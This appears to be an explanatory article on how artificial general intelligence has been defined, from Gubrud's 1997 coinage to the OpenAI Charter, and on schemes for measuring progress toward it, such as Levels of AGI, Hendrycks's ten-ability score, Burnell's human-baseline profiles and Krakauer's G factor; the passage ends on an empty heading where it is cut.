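# Defining artificial general intelligence by what humans can do, and the difficulty of imagining intelligence beyond the human level

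## What does it mean to say that AGI can do anything humans can do, and where does the idea come from?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system with broad abilities, usually one that matches or exceeds humans across most or all cognitive tasks. Narrow AI, such as a chess program, is competent in only one task or a few related tasks, however well it performs them. People disagree about whether any existing system is AGI, partly because researchers have never agreed on a definition.

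Popular accounts describe AGI as a flexible system that teaches itself and can do anything humans can do, but more effectively. Published definitions differ in their qualifiers. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) quotes several rival definitions, including one from Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, of a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". Stanford HAI's glossary entry, *What is AGI (Artificial General Intelligence)?*, defines it as having "general, human-level (or beyond) ability to learn, reason, and apply knowledge" over a wide range of tasks. TechTarget's glossary entry, *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, describes AGI as intended to "perform any task that a human being is capable of", but later requires it only to be as good as humans or better "in most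 areas".

These similar-sounding definitions would classify some systems differently. A system with no body that did every kind of desk work better than the people who now do it would count as AGI under Hassabis's wording. It would not count under TechTarget's, which includes grabbing a set of keys from a pocket among the things AGI should be able to do.

### What a definition has to settle

A definition of AGI has to specify which tasks count, which humans serve as the comparison, whether the machine must match those humans or beat them, and whether it must already do the tasks or only be able to learn them.

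"Any task" is the strictest wording, because a single failure disproves the claim. "Most tasks" allows some failures but requires counting tasks, and it's unclear whether something like cooking is one task or a thousand. Restricting the list to economically valuable work helps a little, since wages and job registers provide a rough count and weighting, but this ignores whatever people do unpaid. Restricting it to cognitive tasks excludes physical work, which is a good part of what people do for a living. Goldfeder and colleagues object to Hassabis's wording because it appears to leave out physical tasks such as walking.

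Most popular definitions of AGI refer to humans without saying which ones. Stanford HAI acknowledges that people mean different things by "human-level intelligence". To compare a system with humans, researchers need a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a specified group of people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, recommends testing a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. It would then report what share of that sample a system outperforms in each of ten mental faculties. A system above the median in all ten would do at least as well as half the sample in each one.

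The median adult is a respectable standard for faculties such as memory or attention, but a very low one for jobs. The median adult cannot set a broken leg or draft a merger contract, so a machine that matched the median adult at every job would be useless at most skilled ones. A definition based on jobs therefore has to compare the machine with the people who hold each job, and no individual human meets that standard. *What is AGI?*, an explainer from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, similarly acknowledges that probably no single person could pass the vocational exams for any long list of occupations, though many unusually skilled people might if they had a whole lifetime to train for each. With experts as the baseline, "anything humans can do" means anything that at least one human can do, so a machine that met this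 definition would have a broader range of abilities than any person who ever lived.

Definitions of AGI usually require a system to "match or exceed" humans, as IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* (Bergmann and Downie, 2024) does. The Charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, sets a higher standard, but for a narrower range of tasks. It requires systems to "outperform" humans at "most economically valuable work". In practice, an exact match may never occur. Current systems have a "jagged profile", with abilities far above human level in some areas and far below it in others. If that persists, many of a system's abilities will already be well past the human level by the time its weakest one reaches it. This is probably the best defence of the phrase "only more effectively" in the popular description.

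A performance definition of AGI goes by the tasks a system can already do, and a learning definition goes by how well it acquires new skills. People do rather poorly by the first standard, since a newborn can do almost nothing and a surgeon usually cannot fly a plane. MIRI illustrates the difference with an imaginary "Kludge AI", a patchwork of the best narrow programs available, which would be terrible at most tasks, mediocre at some and superhuman at a few. MIRI acknowledges that this is also a fair description of many people, but the patchwork could not necessarily apply what it learned in one domain to another. With enough programs added, it would eventually satisfy a performance definition but still fail a learning definition, because its programmers would be doing the learning. The popular description of AGI as a self-learning system that can do anything combines both requirements,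 so it is stricter than either definition.

Goldfeder and colleagues, including the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun, classify definitions of AGI by two of these choices. The first is whether the AI can learn to do tasks or can do them out of the box. The second is which tasks it covers: anything, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. The table below classifies five definitions by their wording, including those from Hassabis and OpenAI discussed above. The other three come from Legg and Hutter, Nilsson, and Goldfeder and colleagues. In 2007, the AI theorists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a formal measure of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, by which they meant every environment a computer could simulate. Nils Nilsson, one of the founding researchers of AI, argued in 2005 for machines that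 people could teach to do any human job. Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and can also take on useful tasks that humans cannot do.

| Definition | Do or learn | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter, 2007 | Do | Anything |
| Hassabis | Do | Anything humans can do, if it is cognitive |
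| OpenAI, Charter | Do | Anything humans can do that is important (most of it) |
| Nilsson, 2005 | Learn | Anything humans can do that is important |
| Goldfeder and colleagues | Learn | Anything important, inside or outside the human range |

Some definitions fit the map only loosely. It has no separate grade for OpenAI's "most", and Nilsson wanted a machine that learns but proposed to test it by the jobs it does. The map also leaves out which humans a machine is compared with and whether it must match or exceed them, so a machine can meet one definition and fail another in the same cell. Even a single wording can be interpreted in different ways. Goldfeder and colleagues list OpenAI's sentence twice in their catalogue of failed definitions, once mistakenly under another paper's name, and reject it for different reasons. They object in one entry that a definition restricted to paid work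 is not general, and in the other that nobody could keep up with the growing set of tasks to test. Their own proposal drops the word "general" because, they argue, humans are specialists too.

### Breadth, level and likeness

Generality is the breadth of tasks a system can do or learn, not how well it does each of them. A pocket calculator is far better than any human at long division but has almost no generality. A capable ten-year-old has a great deal of generality without being the best in the world at anything. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, also had little generality. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) point out in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* that it could not apply its skill to any other problem without substantial reprogramming by humans. They make the same criticism of Watson, the IBM system that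 won the quiz show *Jeopardy* in 2011. Engineers would have had to rebuild much of Watson to use its technology in insurance or a call centre, which Adams and colleagues liken to performing brain surgery on a person before each new sort of task.

The word "general" can be confusing here because psychologists also speak of general intelligence, or *g*, a factor behind the correlation between a person's scores on different mental tests. They use *g* to compare people, which makes it closer to a level of intelligence than to a breadth of abilities. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, counts the echo of *g* as one of the term's strengths. He also mentions having formally defined the generality of an intelligence as distinct from its degree.

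Large language models (LLMs) have made it harder to distinguish narrow AI from general AI. LLMs are neural networks that learn to predict text, and they underlie most current general-purpose AI systems. TechTarget classifies GPT-3 and GPT-4, two of OpenAI's earlier models, as narrow AI, but in the same entry it credits the technology with consistently emulating general human intelligence. The two claims are hard to reconcile. Some researchers have even claimed that AGI already exists.

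Human-level and human-like are different properties. A system is human-level if it performs as well as some stated group of humans, and human-like if it works by processes similar to theirs, whatever its level. A calculator does arithmetic at a superhuman level but not in the way humans do, while a faithful simulation of a confused person would be human-like but would do poorly at many tasks. Burnell and colleagues base their scheme on human mental faculties but measure only what a system accomplishes, not how it does it. They expect some aspects of human cognition to be irrelevant to machines, and machines to have processes that humans lack.

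Two habits of thought blur this distinction. Anthropomorphism is attributing human traits, motives or experiences to something that is not human, as when someone assumes that a chess program feels nervous in a lost position. Anthropocentrism is treating humans as the measure for judging other minds, as when someone calls a chess player good because he beats other people, even though cheap software easily beats him.

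Superintelligence is a level of ability beyond AGI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it, in a paper whose surviving version dates from December 1997, as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Bostrom (1997) included scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields, and left open whether the intellect would be a digital computer, a network of computers, cultured brain tissue or something else. Measured against the four choices, this definition is unusually explicit because it specifies the humans (the best), the level (much smarter) and the range (practically every field). Every superintelligence would count as AGI under a "match or exceed" definition, but an AGI need not be a superintelligence if the baseline is the median adult. If the baseline is the best expert at each task, the gap is much smaller, and some of the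 public argument about whether AGI and superintelligence are the same thing arises because people don't state which baseline they are using.

### From the imitation game to the OpenAI Charter

The idea is older than the term "AGI" and owes much to the British mathematician Alan Turing. He showed that one machine with the right program could do the work of any other computing machine. He concluded, in a passage that Nilsson (2008) quotes on a lecture slide in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, that nobody needs "an infinity of different machines doing different jobs" when a single machine can be programmed to do them. In 1950 he proposed the imitation game, now better known as the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine. The machine succeeds if the judge cannot tell which is which. Turing meant the game to replace the question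 of whether machines can think, which he considered too meaningless to discuss.

Turing's imitation game is an odd test of a machine's level of intelligence because the judge rewards the machine for seeming human, at least in conversation. Turing noticed that superhuman arithmetic would give the machine away, so it would have to make mistakes on purpose.

Work was the other early yardstick. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. This is very close to today's popular description of AGI. Simon made the forecast for a book about how automation would affect management and employment. Those effects depend on how much human labour a machine can replace, not on whether a judge would mistake it for a person.

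Simon and his colleagues had earlier hoped that chess would offer a shortcut. In 1958, in a passage that MIRI quotes, he, Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem "to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". But they cautioned that there might be some trick, as different from human thought as the wheel is from the human leg, that would let a machine play excellent chess without teaching anyone anything about thinking. As late as 1976, the statistician I. J. Good still expected a program of grandmaster strength to bring machine "ultra-intelligence" within reach. Programs later reached that strength, but they could only play chess. According to Adams and colleagues, most of the field meanwhile settled for narrow systems, and the people who still wanted the original goal had no word for it.

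The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland. He wrote it for a conference on molecular nanotechnology, the proposed manufacture of goods atom by atom, and he was worried about an arms race. Factories that copied themselves, or an arms industry that ran without people, would let a country multiply its arsenal in a very short time, and rivals of roughly equal strength would feel pressure to strike first. AI mattered to this argument because, in Gubrud's account, people limited the pace of arms production. They tire, go home, make mistakes and "resist being herded into senseless wars", but automation had always lacked "a general replacement for the human brain".

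He therefore defined the term to mean AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that people could use "in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. The systems did not have to resemble the brain, be conscious, or have any competence beyond what the application needed. His examples range from organising a mine to planning a battle. Burnell and colleagues omit the words "industrial or military" when they quote this definition in their short history of the term, which makes it read like a definition of a mind, although he wrote it to address a weapons problem.

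Gubrud also argued that "merely to reproduce human intelligence is thus probably to surpass human capability", since the machine would work without breaks and have direct access to databases and fast calculation, and each new copy would not need twenty years of schooling. This argument is stronger than the ones popular descriptions usually give for saying "more effectively", and it doesn't assume that the machine is any cleverer than a person. He thought real systems would be "only roughly anthropomorphic" and would develop through unexpected forms, "bypassing human equivalence".

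Hardly anyone in AI noticed this first use, and the term spread from a second, independent coinage. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to powerful AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Its provisional title was "Real AI", which Goertzel knew was too provocative. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it. The obvious alternative was "strong AI", which the inventor Ray Kurzweil was using, but it implied that every existing system was "weak", which seemed needlessly insulting to people who had built systems such as a champion chess program. The term also already had a meaning in philosophy, where John Searle had used it for the thesis that a machine which behaves as if it had a mind really has one. The new name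 avoided the argument over whether machines can have minds, but Goertzel lists faults in it too, including that no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general.

The dates are unsettled. Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg, date his suggestion to 2001 and cite the book as a 2007 work. Goertzel remembers the suggestion as coming in "2002 or so" and says the book was published in 2005. Legg and Goertzel were both there, and the order of events is the same in both accounts.

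Goertzel and Pennachin needed a different sort of definition from Gubrud's, because their book's title had to cover many research programmes. They described AI systems with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" that can solve a variety of complex problems in varied settings and can also "learn to solve new problems that they didn't know about" when they were built. This definition doesn't mention humans, set a baseline, list jobs or claim to cover every problem. It does require learning, and also self-understanding, which Gubrud would have counted as optional. It is the furthest of the early definitions from "anything humans can do", although it comes from the book that gave the field its name.

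In his 2005 article *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, Nilsson returned to the idea of measuring AI by the work it can do. He complained that researchers were building special-purpose systems and had lost sight of the larger aim. Real human-level AI, he argued, would imply that machines could take over "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay". He proposed replacing the Turing test with an employment test, in which programs "must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans", as quoted in Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*. Progress would be measured by the fraction of those jobs that machines could do. Machines would only need to be capable of doing the jobs, not actually be given them, because many of the jobs will disappear anyway, as making buggy whips did.

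Three years later, Nilsson showed students a sample from a public register of more than 1,500 occupations and asked which ones machines could take on. The sample included paralegals and computer programmers, but also dishwashers, roofers' helpers, home health aides, and marriage and family counsellors. A machine that could only think would fail this test for a large share of the jobs. *Beyond the Turing Test*, an essay from Am I Stronger Yet?, phrases Nilsson's new question about an AI as "can it hold down a job".

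Since nobody could run 1,500 occupational trials, others looked for a single task that might stand in for the rest. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak said in a 2007 interview that he doubted any robot would ever make coffee in a stranger's home. Adams and colleagues turned the remark into a test, which they called a special case of Nilsson's. A robot arrives at an ordinary home whose owner has agreed to the trial but has no special knowledge of robots. It must knock or ring, explain itself, find the kitchen and the supplies, make the coffee to the owner's taste, and serve it in another room. It may ask questions but not receive physical help. Most ten-year-olds could pass after a week of practice in different homes.

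Goertzel proposed another stand-in, the robot college student test. A robot passes if it can enrol at a human university, take classes the same way human students do and get a degree. MIRI considers this probably harder than making coffee, and the employment test harder still. It provisionally adopts the employment test.

Both stand-ins assume, as Newell, Shaw and Simon did about chess, that some one achievement is so demanding that only a general system could reach it. Adams and colleagues give a reason to be more confident this time, which is that kitchens vary so much that preparing a robot for each one would cost too much. The only economical way to pass would be to build a machine that could learn any domestic chore. That is plausible, but it is a claim about what engineers can afford. Google's driverless car, an example in the same MIRI explainer, is an awkward precedent. It might have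 looked like proof of AGI to a researcher in the 1960s, but it got around partly because Google had mapped the roads in fine detail beforehand.

The most influential wording comes from OpenAI's Charter, which The Next Web reported on April 10, 2018, in *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines*. The Charter says the company's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI needed a way to tell when its mission was complete, even if its work helped someone else build AGI first. The definition keeps Nilsson's yardstick but drops his interest in teachable machines. It also requires autonomy, which excludes tools that only make workers more productive. A few lines later, The Next Web's report loosened the definition, saying that OpenAI wanted to make machines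 smarter than people.

OpenAI has since given the term less prominence. In 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, published *Our principles*, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes as more concerned with the present and with questions of power than the Charter was. The new document still mentions possible collaboration with "other AGI efforts".

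## How could anyone check that a machine matches humans at every task?

Nobody can test a machine on every task that humans do, so measuring progress towards AGI requires a smaller test and an argument that it represents the rest. Researchers have tried grading machines against skilled people, scoring them on a fixed list of mental abilities, and comparing their results with those of a sample of the public.

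### Grading a machine against skilled adults

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, proposed a grading scheme called Levels of AGI, which has separate grades for a system's performance and its breadth. Most performance grades are percentiles. A system at the 90th percentile does better than 90 of every 100 people in the comparison group.

| Level | Name | Performance required |
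|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | None |
| 1 | Emerging | Equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better |
| 2 | Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3 | Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4 | Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5 | Superhuman | Better than every human |

The comparison group consists of adults who have the relevant skill, such as people who know Portuguese for translating it, or surgeons for removing an appendix. This avoids comparing machines with the median adult, who can do neither. A system's breadth is classed as either narrow or general. Deep Blue and AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that plays the board game Go, are narrow systems at level 4. No general system had reached that level.

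A tester would grade a general system by choosing a set of cognitive tasks, finding skilled adults for each one, comparing the scores, and awarding the highest level that the system reaches on most of the tasks. A Competent AGI could therefore be superhuman at some tasks and very poor at a few others. The tasks include learning new skills, so the scheme overlaps slightly with definitions based on learning, although the grades measure performance.

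The difficulty is in choosing the tasks. Morris and colleagues define levels of performance but don't specify which tasks to test, so two testers with different lists could both follow the rules and still assign the same system different levels. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), which builds on these levels, reports that it was still hard to say exactly what stage LLMs had reached. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, also attribute to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel the criticism that the breadth axis treats a system as either narrow or general, when breadth is surely a matter of degree.

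### Ten abilities at ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) provides a test, or at least a detailed outline of what one should cover. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of "a well-educated adult". Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which most major intelligence tests now follow.

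Psychologists arrived at this theory through factor analysis. They gave many different tests to large numbers of people, looked for groups of tests on which the same people tended to do well, and inferred an ability behind each group. For example, if people who remember lists of digits well also tend to remember lists of words well, a shared memory ability would explain the pattern. The theory has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

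Hendrycks and colleagues split ten broad abilities into narrower ones and described tasks for each. Many of the tasks resemble intelligence test items, such as listing palindromes or working out which flat shape folds into a cube. Others are closer to daily life, such as recalling a grocery list from an earlier conversation. Each broad ability is worth ten points, and a total of 100 means AGI. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

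| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Each score is the sum of smaller scores. GPT-5's 7 for reasoning consists of full marks for deduction, planning and theory of mind (working out what other people know), half marks for induction, and none for adaptation, the ability to infer an unstated sorting rule from feedback. Ten of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4 came from sight and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero. Neither model scored any points for storing new memories.

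These scores are now dated, so 57% may not be what current systems would score. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within the next year, mainly because of problems such as continual learning and hallucination (confident but made-up output).

Hendrycks and colleagues published descriptions of tasks, with examples, instead of an automatically marked test. Other people can use these to mark a system themselves with the best tests available at the time. This makes the scheme harder to game than a fixed set of questions, because a developer cannot simply train a model on the answers. But Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different markers can reach different totals, so a gap of a few points between two models may only reflect who marked them.

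### Whether strengths can make up for gaps

Reading a total of 57% as slightly more than halfway to AGI depends on adding the scores up. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that the arithmetic mean assumes "compensability", meaning that strength in one ability can offset weakness in another. A point counts the same in every ability, so GPT-5's tenth point in mathematics makes up for a missing point in memory.

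The geometric mean makes a different assumption. Instead of adding the ten scores and dividing by ten, it multiplies them and takes the tenth root:

Arithmetic mean: (9 + 10 + 10 + 7 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 4 + 6 + 3) ÷ 10 = 5.7, or 57%

Geometric mean: (9 × 10 × 10 × 7 × 4 × 0 × 4 × 4 × 6 × 3)^(1/10) = 0

A single score of zero makes the geometric mean zero, however high the other scores are. When all the scores are above zero, high scores still raise the mean, but an extra point raises it more where the score is low. Raising one score from 1 to 2 increases the mean as much as raising another from 5 to 10.

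Both belong to a family of means. For n scores, the general formula is ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) ÷ n)^(1/p), where the exponent p sets how far strengths can make up for gaps. Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, the formula approaches the geometric mean, and at −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores even more. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score. The table below applies four of these rules to GPT-5's published scores, then to the same scores with memory storage raised from 0 to 3, a change Fourati uses to imagine a successor.

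| Rule | Published scores | Memory storage raised to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 57% | 60% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 54% |
| Harmonic mean | 0% | 49% |
| Lowest score | 0% | 30% |

Adding three points to one ability barely changes the arithmetic mean, but it raises the geometric mean from zero to more than half. Neither mean seems to describe the improvement sensibly. A model that gained a modest memory would probably be more useful than a three-point rise suggests, but it would not have gone from no general ability to half that of a well-educated adult.

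Fourati's table gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16% because he replaces each zero score with a tiny positive number, which keeps the whole mean from being zero. (His arithmetic mean is 58%, a point higher than the total above.) The result depends largely on the replacement number. The geometric mean of the ten published scores is 15% if the zero counts as one-millionth of full marks and 39% if it counts as one-hundredth.

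His preferred measure averages results over all values of p from −1 to 1, and scores GPT-4 at 7% and GPT-5 at 24%. He points out that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, and that these results are much closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support for his measure, since percentages on unrelated scales can easily agree by chance.

The better argument for a strict mean is that abilities depend on one another. Reasoning requires working memory, and learning requires a way to store what is learned, so a serious gap in one ability can hold back all the others. Hendrycks and colleagues agree, warning that a system scoring 90% overall with no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the ten scores alongside the total.

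But a geometric mean can also be badly misleading. A deaf adult who scored full marks on everything except hearing would have an arithmetic mean of 90% and a geometric mean of zero, and zero is an absurd measure of that person's general intelligence. People can compensate for their weaknesses. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) gives the example of a student who procrastinates, gets a D in a midterm and then works twice as hard.

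Machines have workarounds too, which Hendrycks and colleagues call "capability contortions". A model that cannot store memories can reread a very long record of earlier work, and a model with unreliable recall can search the web. Hendrycks and colleagues think rereading the record takes a lot of computation, and they expect it to fail on jobs that need days or weeks of accumulated context. If so, the workaround is good enough for a one-hour job but not a one-month job, and no single value of p is right for both.

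A strict mean also depends on how finely someone divides the abilities. GPT-5 got full marks for recognising speech but none for rhythm, musical judgement or distinguishing the sounds within words. Adding these marks gives it 60% for hearing, but the score fell to nearly zero when Fourati took their geometric mean instead. With enough subdivisions, almost any system or person will score zero on something.

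### A profile in place of a total

Burnell and colleagues don't calculate a total score, so they don't have to choose which kind of mean to take across abilities. In the first of their scheme's three stages, a system is tested on many tasks for each of ten mental faculties. Eight of these are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

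Testers should keep the tasks private so that no system has seen the answers, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results. The tasks should vary in format, because format alone can help or hurt the performance of both people and machines. They should also range from easy to very hard for people, since machines fail at some things that people find easy.

In the second stage, the sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The third stage is to calculate the percentage of the sample that the system beats in each of the ten faculties and plot the results as a profile.

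A machine that beat the median in all ten faculties would be more of an all-rounder than most people, even if it excelled at nothing. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in 1,000 would be above the median in every one (one half to the tenth power is 1/1,024). People who are good at one thing tend to be good at others, so the real share would be higher, but still well below half.

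Burnell and colleagues also describe a system that scores at the 99th percentile in all ten. They prefer this threshold to beating the best person in the sample, because the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate. They would still want to scrutinize such a system further, since no practical sample is likely to include the full range of human ability.

The profiles in Burnell and colleagues' March 2026 paper describe imaginary systems. Good tests exist for some faculties, but there are large gaps for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. Many of the good tests are also public, so models may have trained on them. Burnell and colleagues conclude that existing benchmarks cannot reliably support the comparison they want.

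The two lists of ten also differ. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed a tenth of the marks, while Burnell and colleagues measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware and networks. Leaving speed out would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to 60%. Burnell and colleagues include control of a body or robot under generation, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skills. Both lists draw on decades of research into human cognition, so that research is evidently compatible with more than one list.

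### Can any list stand in for every task?

The obvious objection to all these schemes is that no list of tasks covers "any task". A system that passed every test on the list might still fail a task that isn't on it.

The usual reply is that a test doesn't need to include every task if it covers the abilities behind them. A driving examiner tests a candidate on only a few roads, because someone who can steer, brake and read signs on those will probably manage on the rest. Similarly, a system with good memory, reasoning and perception should manage tasks that nobody thought to test.

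Exams work for people because human abilities carry over from one task to similar ones in ways that examiners understand. It is less clear that exams work for machines. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes a pattern familiar to users of generative AI, in which a model answers one question correctly and then gives a confident wrong answer to a question that looks almost the same. Small changes in phrasing or formatting can be enough to cause the error. The paper cites a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) in which AI substantially improved the work of management consultants on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that seemed similar.

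A jagged profile can mean that a system is uneven between abilities or within one. GPT-5 scored 10 for mathematics and 0 for memory storage, and a ten-part profile shows that gap well. But if a system gets one question right and a nearly identical one wrong, an average over many questions hides the difference. A system that scores 70% for reasoning might reliably solve seven kinds of problem out of ten, or it might fail unpredictably at three problems in ten of every kind. An employer would much prefer the first system, because its failures are easy to plan around.

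Researchers disagree about how systematic AI's uneven performance is. *Cognitive Dark Matter* attributes the unevenness to specific missing abilities, including metacognition, cognitive flexibility and common sense. It argues that because machines lack the processes behind human performance, people's intuitions about how an AI's behaviour will carry over from one task to another are badly wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues also blame particular weaknesses, and worry that workarounds lead people to think AI is too uneven to understand systematically.

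Researchers have not got very far in measuring jaggedness, which is how unevenly a model performs across tasks. In January 2026, Morris and others at Google DeepMind published a technical report on it, *Characterizing model jaggedness supports safety and usability*. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026), which tests how well models come up with scientific ideas, still describes the systematic study of jaggedness as at an early stage.

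Burnell and colleagues concede much of the objection. They have good theoretical reasons to expect each faculty to matter in practice. For example, a system that cannot plan should struggle with long projects. But they say researchers still need to demonstrate the connection, and that anyone who intends to use a system for a particular job must test it on that job.

A single failure would disprove the claim that a machine matches humans at every task. No number of passes can prove the claim, but a long run of them would make it more credible, especially if the tasks were chosen by people trying to make the system fail.

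### Which humans set the standard?

A machine's result can depend on which people it is compared with. Suppose that one adult in ten can write computer programs, and that a system programs better than half of those who can. Levels of AGI compares systems with skilled adults, so it would place this one at the 50th percentile and rate it Competent. The same system would be at the 95th percentile of all adults, because it also beats the nine in ten who cannot program.

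Both figures are correct, but they answer different questions. A company that wants to replace a programmer needs the first, while someone who wants to know whether a machine has the mental range of an ordinary person needs the second. Burnell and colleagues defend their sample by saying that they want a wide range of people, but also want to know how systems will cope with situations that require adult knowledge and some formal education.

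The "well-educated adult" that Hendrycks and colleagues use as their standard is more an ideal than a sample of real people. They acknowledge that a score of 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list, not merely someone with a college degree. A graduate who had forgotten calculus and had no sense of rhythm would lose marks. GPT-5's 57% is therefore a percentage of full marks, and comparing it with a typical graduate would require knowing what typical graduates score. Burnell and colleagues criticise existing measures, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance. The test's examples are also specific to English and to particular cultures, as Hendrycks and colleagues admit, so a well-educated adult from elsewhere might do worse for reasons unrelated to intelligence.

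### Do tests made for people measure the same thing in machines?

Psychologists ask people to repeat eight digits backwards because people who do this well also tend to do well at other tasks that need working memory. A computer program of a few lines can reverse a million digits, but that doesn't show it can do anything else. A test designed for humans might be similarly uninformative about an LLM, though less obviously so.

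Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) examines how AI models' scores on different tests correlate. He treated each model like a person taking a set of tests, and collected the scores of 39 models, released between February 2019 and December 2025, on 14 benchmarks. Only 42% of the possible scores were available.

He then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of test scores that captures the most variation between test-takers. If the models that do well on one test do well on all of them, this combination captures nearly all the variation. He calls the combination G, after the psychologists' *g*. In 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, two levels of mathematics, programming and graduate-level science, G captured 90% of the variation, compared with the usual 40% to 60% for people.

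Part of the 90% arises because newer models are better at everything. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the figure fell to 77%. He also compared two periods short enough that the trend has little effect. G captured 92% of the variation among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among seven models from April to September 2024. He explains this drop by saying that AI companies had all been following the same recipe, larger models with more data, and then began to specialise in different methods, such as having models write out long chains of reasoning or giving them extra training in programming.

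The fall is suggestive, but each period includes only seven models, and Krakauer himself calls rigorous conclusions provisional. The general factor passed his statistical test in both periods. A second factor would be the clearest sign that machine ability was splitting into separate dimensions, but no second factor passed the test in any analysis.

His evidence that models gain one ability at the expense of another is weaker than it looks. After subtracting G, the general factor, from the five sets of scores, he found that seven of the ten correlations between pairs of benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24. But G weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero. A model that is above its own average on one benchmark must be below it on others. For five benchmarks with similar amounts of leftover variation, this forces an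 average correlation of about −0.25 whether or not there is any real trade-off.

Krakauer also argues that if models were approaching AGI, a single factor should account for more and more of their performance. That doesn't follow from a definition of AGI based on breadth. G, like *g*, only describes differences between test-takers, so if every model could do every task perfectly, there would be no variation and therefore no factor.

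The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory groups abilities by which test scores are correlated in people. Krakauer used AI researchers' benchmarks, not human intelligence tests, so his study doesn't show directly that these groupings fail for machines. It does show that scores are much more strongly correlated in LLMs than in people, and it gives some reason to think that the pattern changes as companies change their methods. Developers can also train a model to do well on a known benchmark, or train many models on much the same text, and either could produce correlations that have nothing to do with a shared mental ability.

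Hendrycks and colleagues could partly reply that their ten abilities can serve as a checklist of what a well-educated adult can do. The checklist doesn't assume anything about how a machine's abilities fit together, since a machine that can summarise a novel or follow a film can do so whatever method it uses. This is fair for the listed tasks, although the researchers themselves say that solving their examples doesn't prove that a system has the ability. It doesn't help with unlisted tasks, where testers infer what a machine can do from how abilities go together in humans.

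Tools make the comparison even harder. If a system can search the web, a history quiz tests its ability to search rather than its memory. Burnell and colleagues would still test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and give the human sample the same tools. Krakauer agrees that tools belong in the test, and compares testing a tool-using model without them to testing a literate person while forbidding them to write. Hendrycks and colleagues, however, regard search as a workaround that can hide a defect in memory. Testing with tools is probably better for learning what a system can do for its users, but anyone trying to find out why it fails will want the tools switched off for at least some tests.

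### How wording changes forecasts

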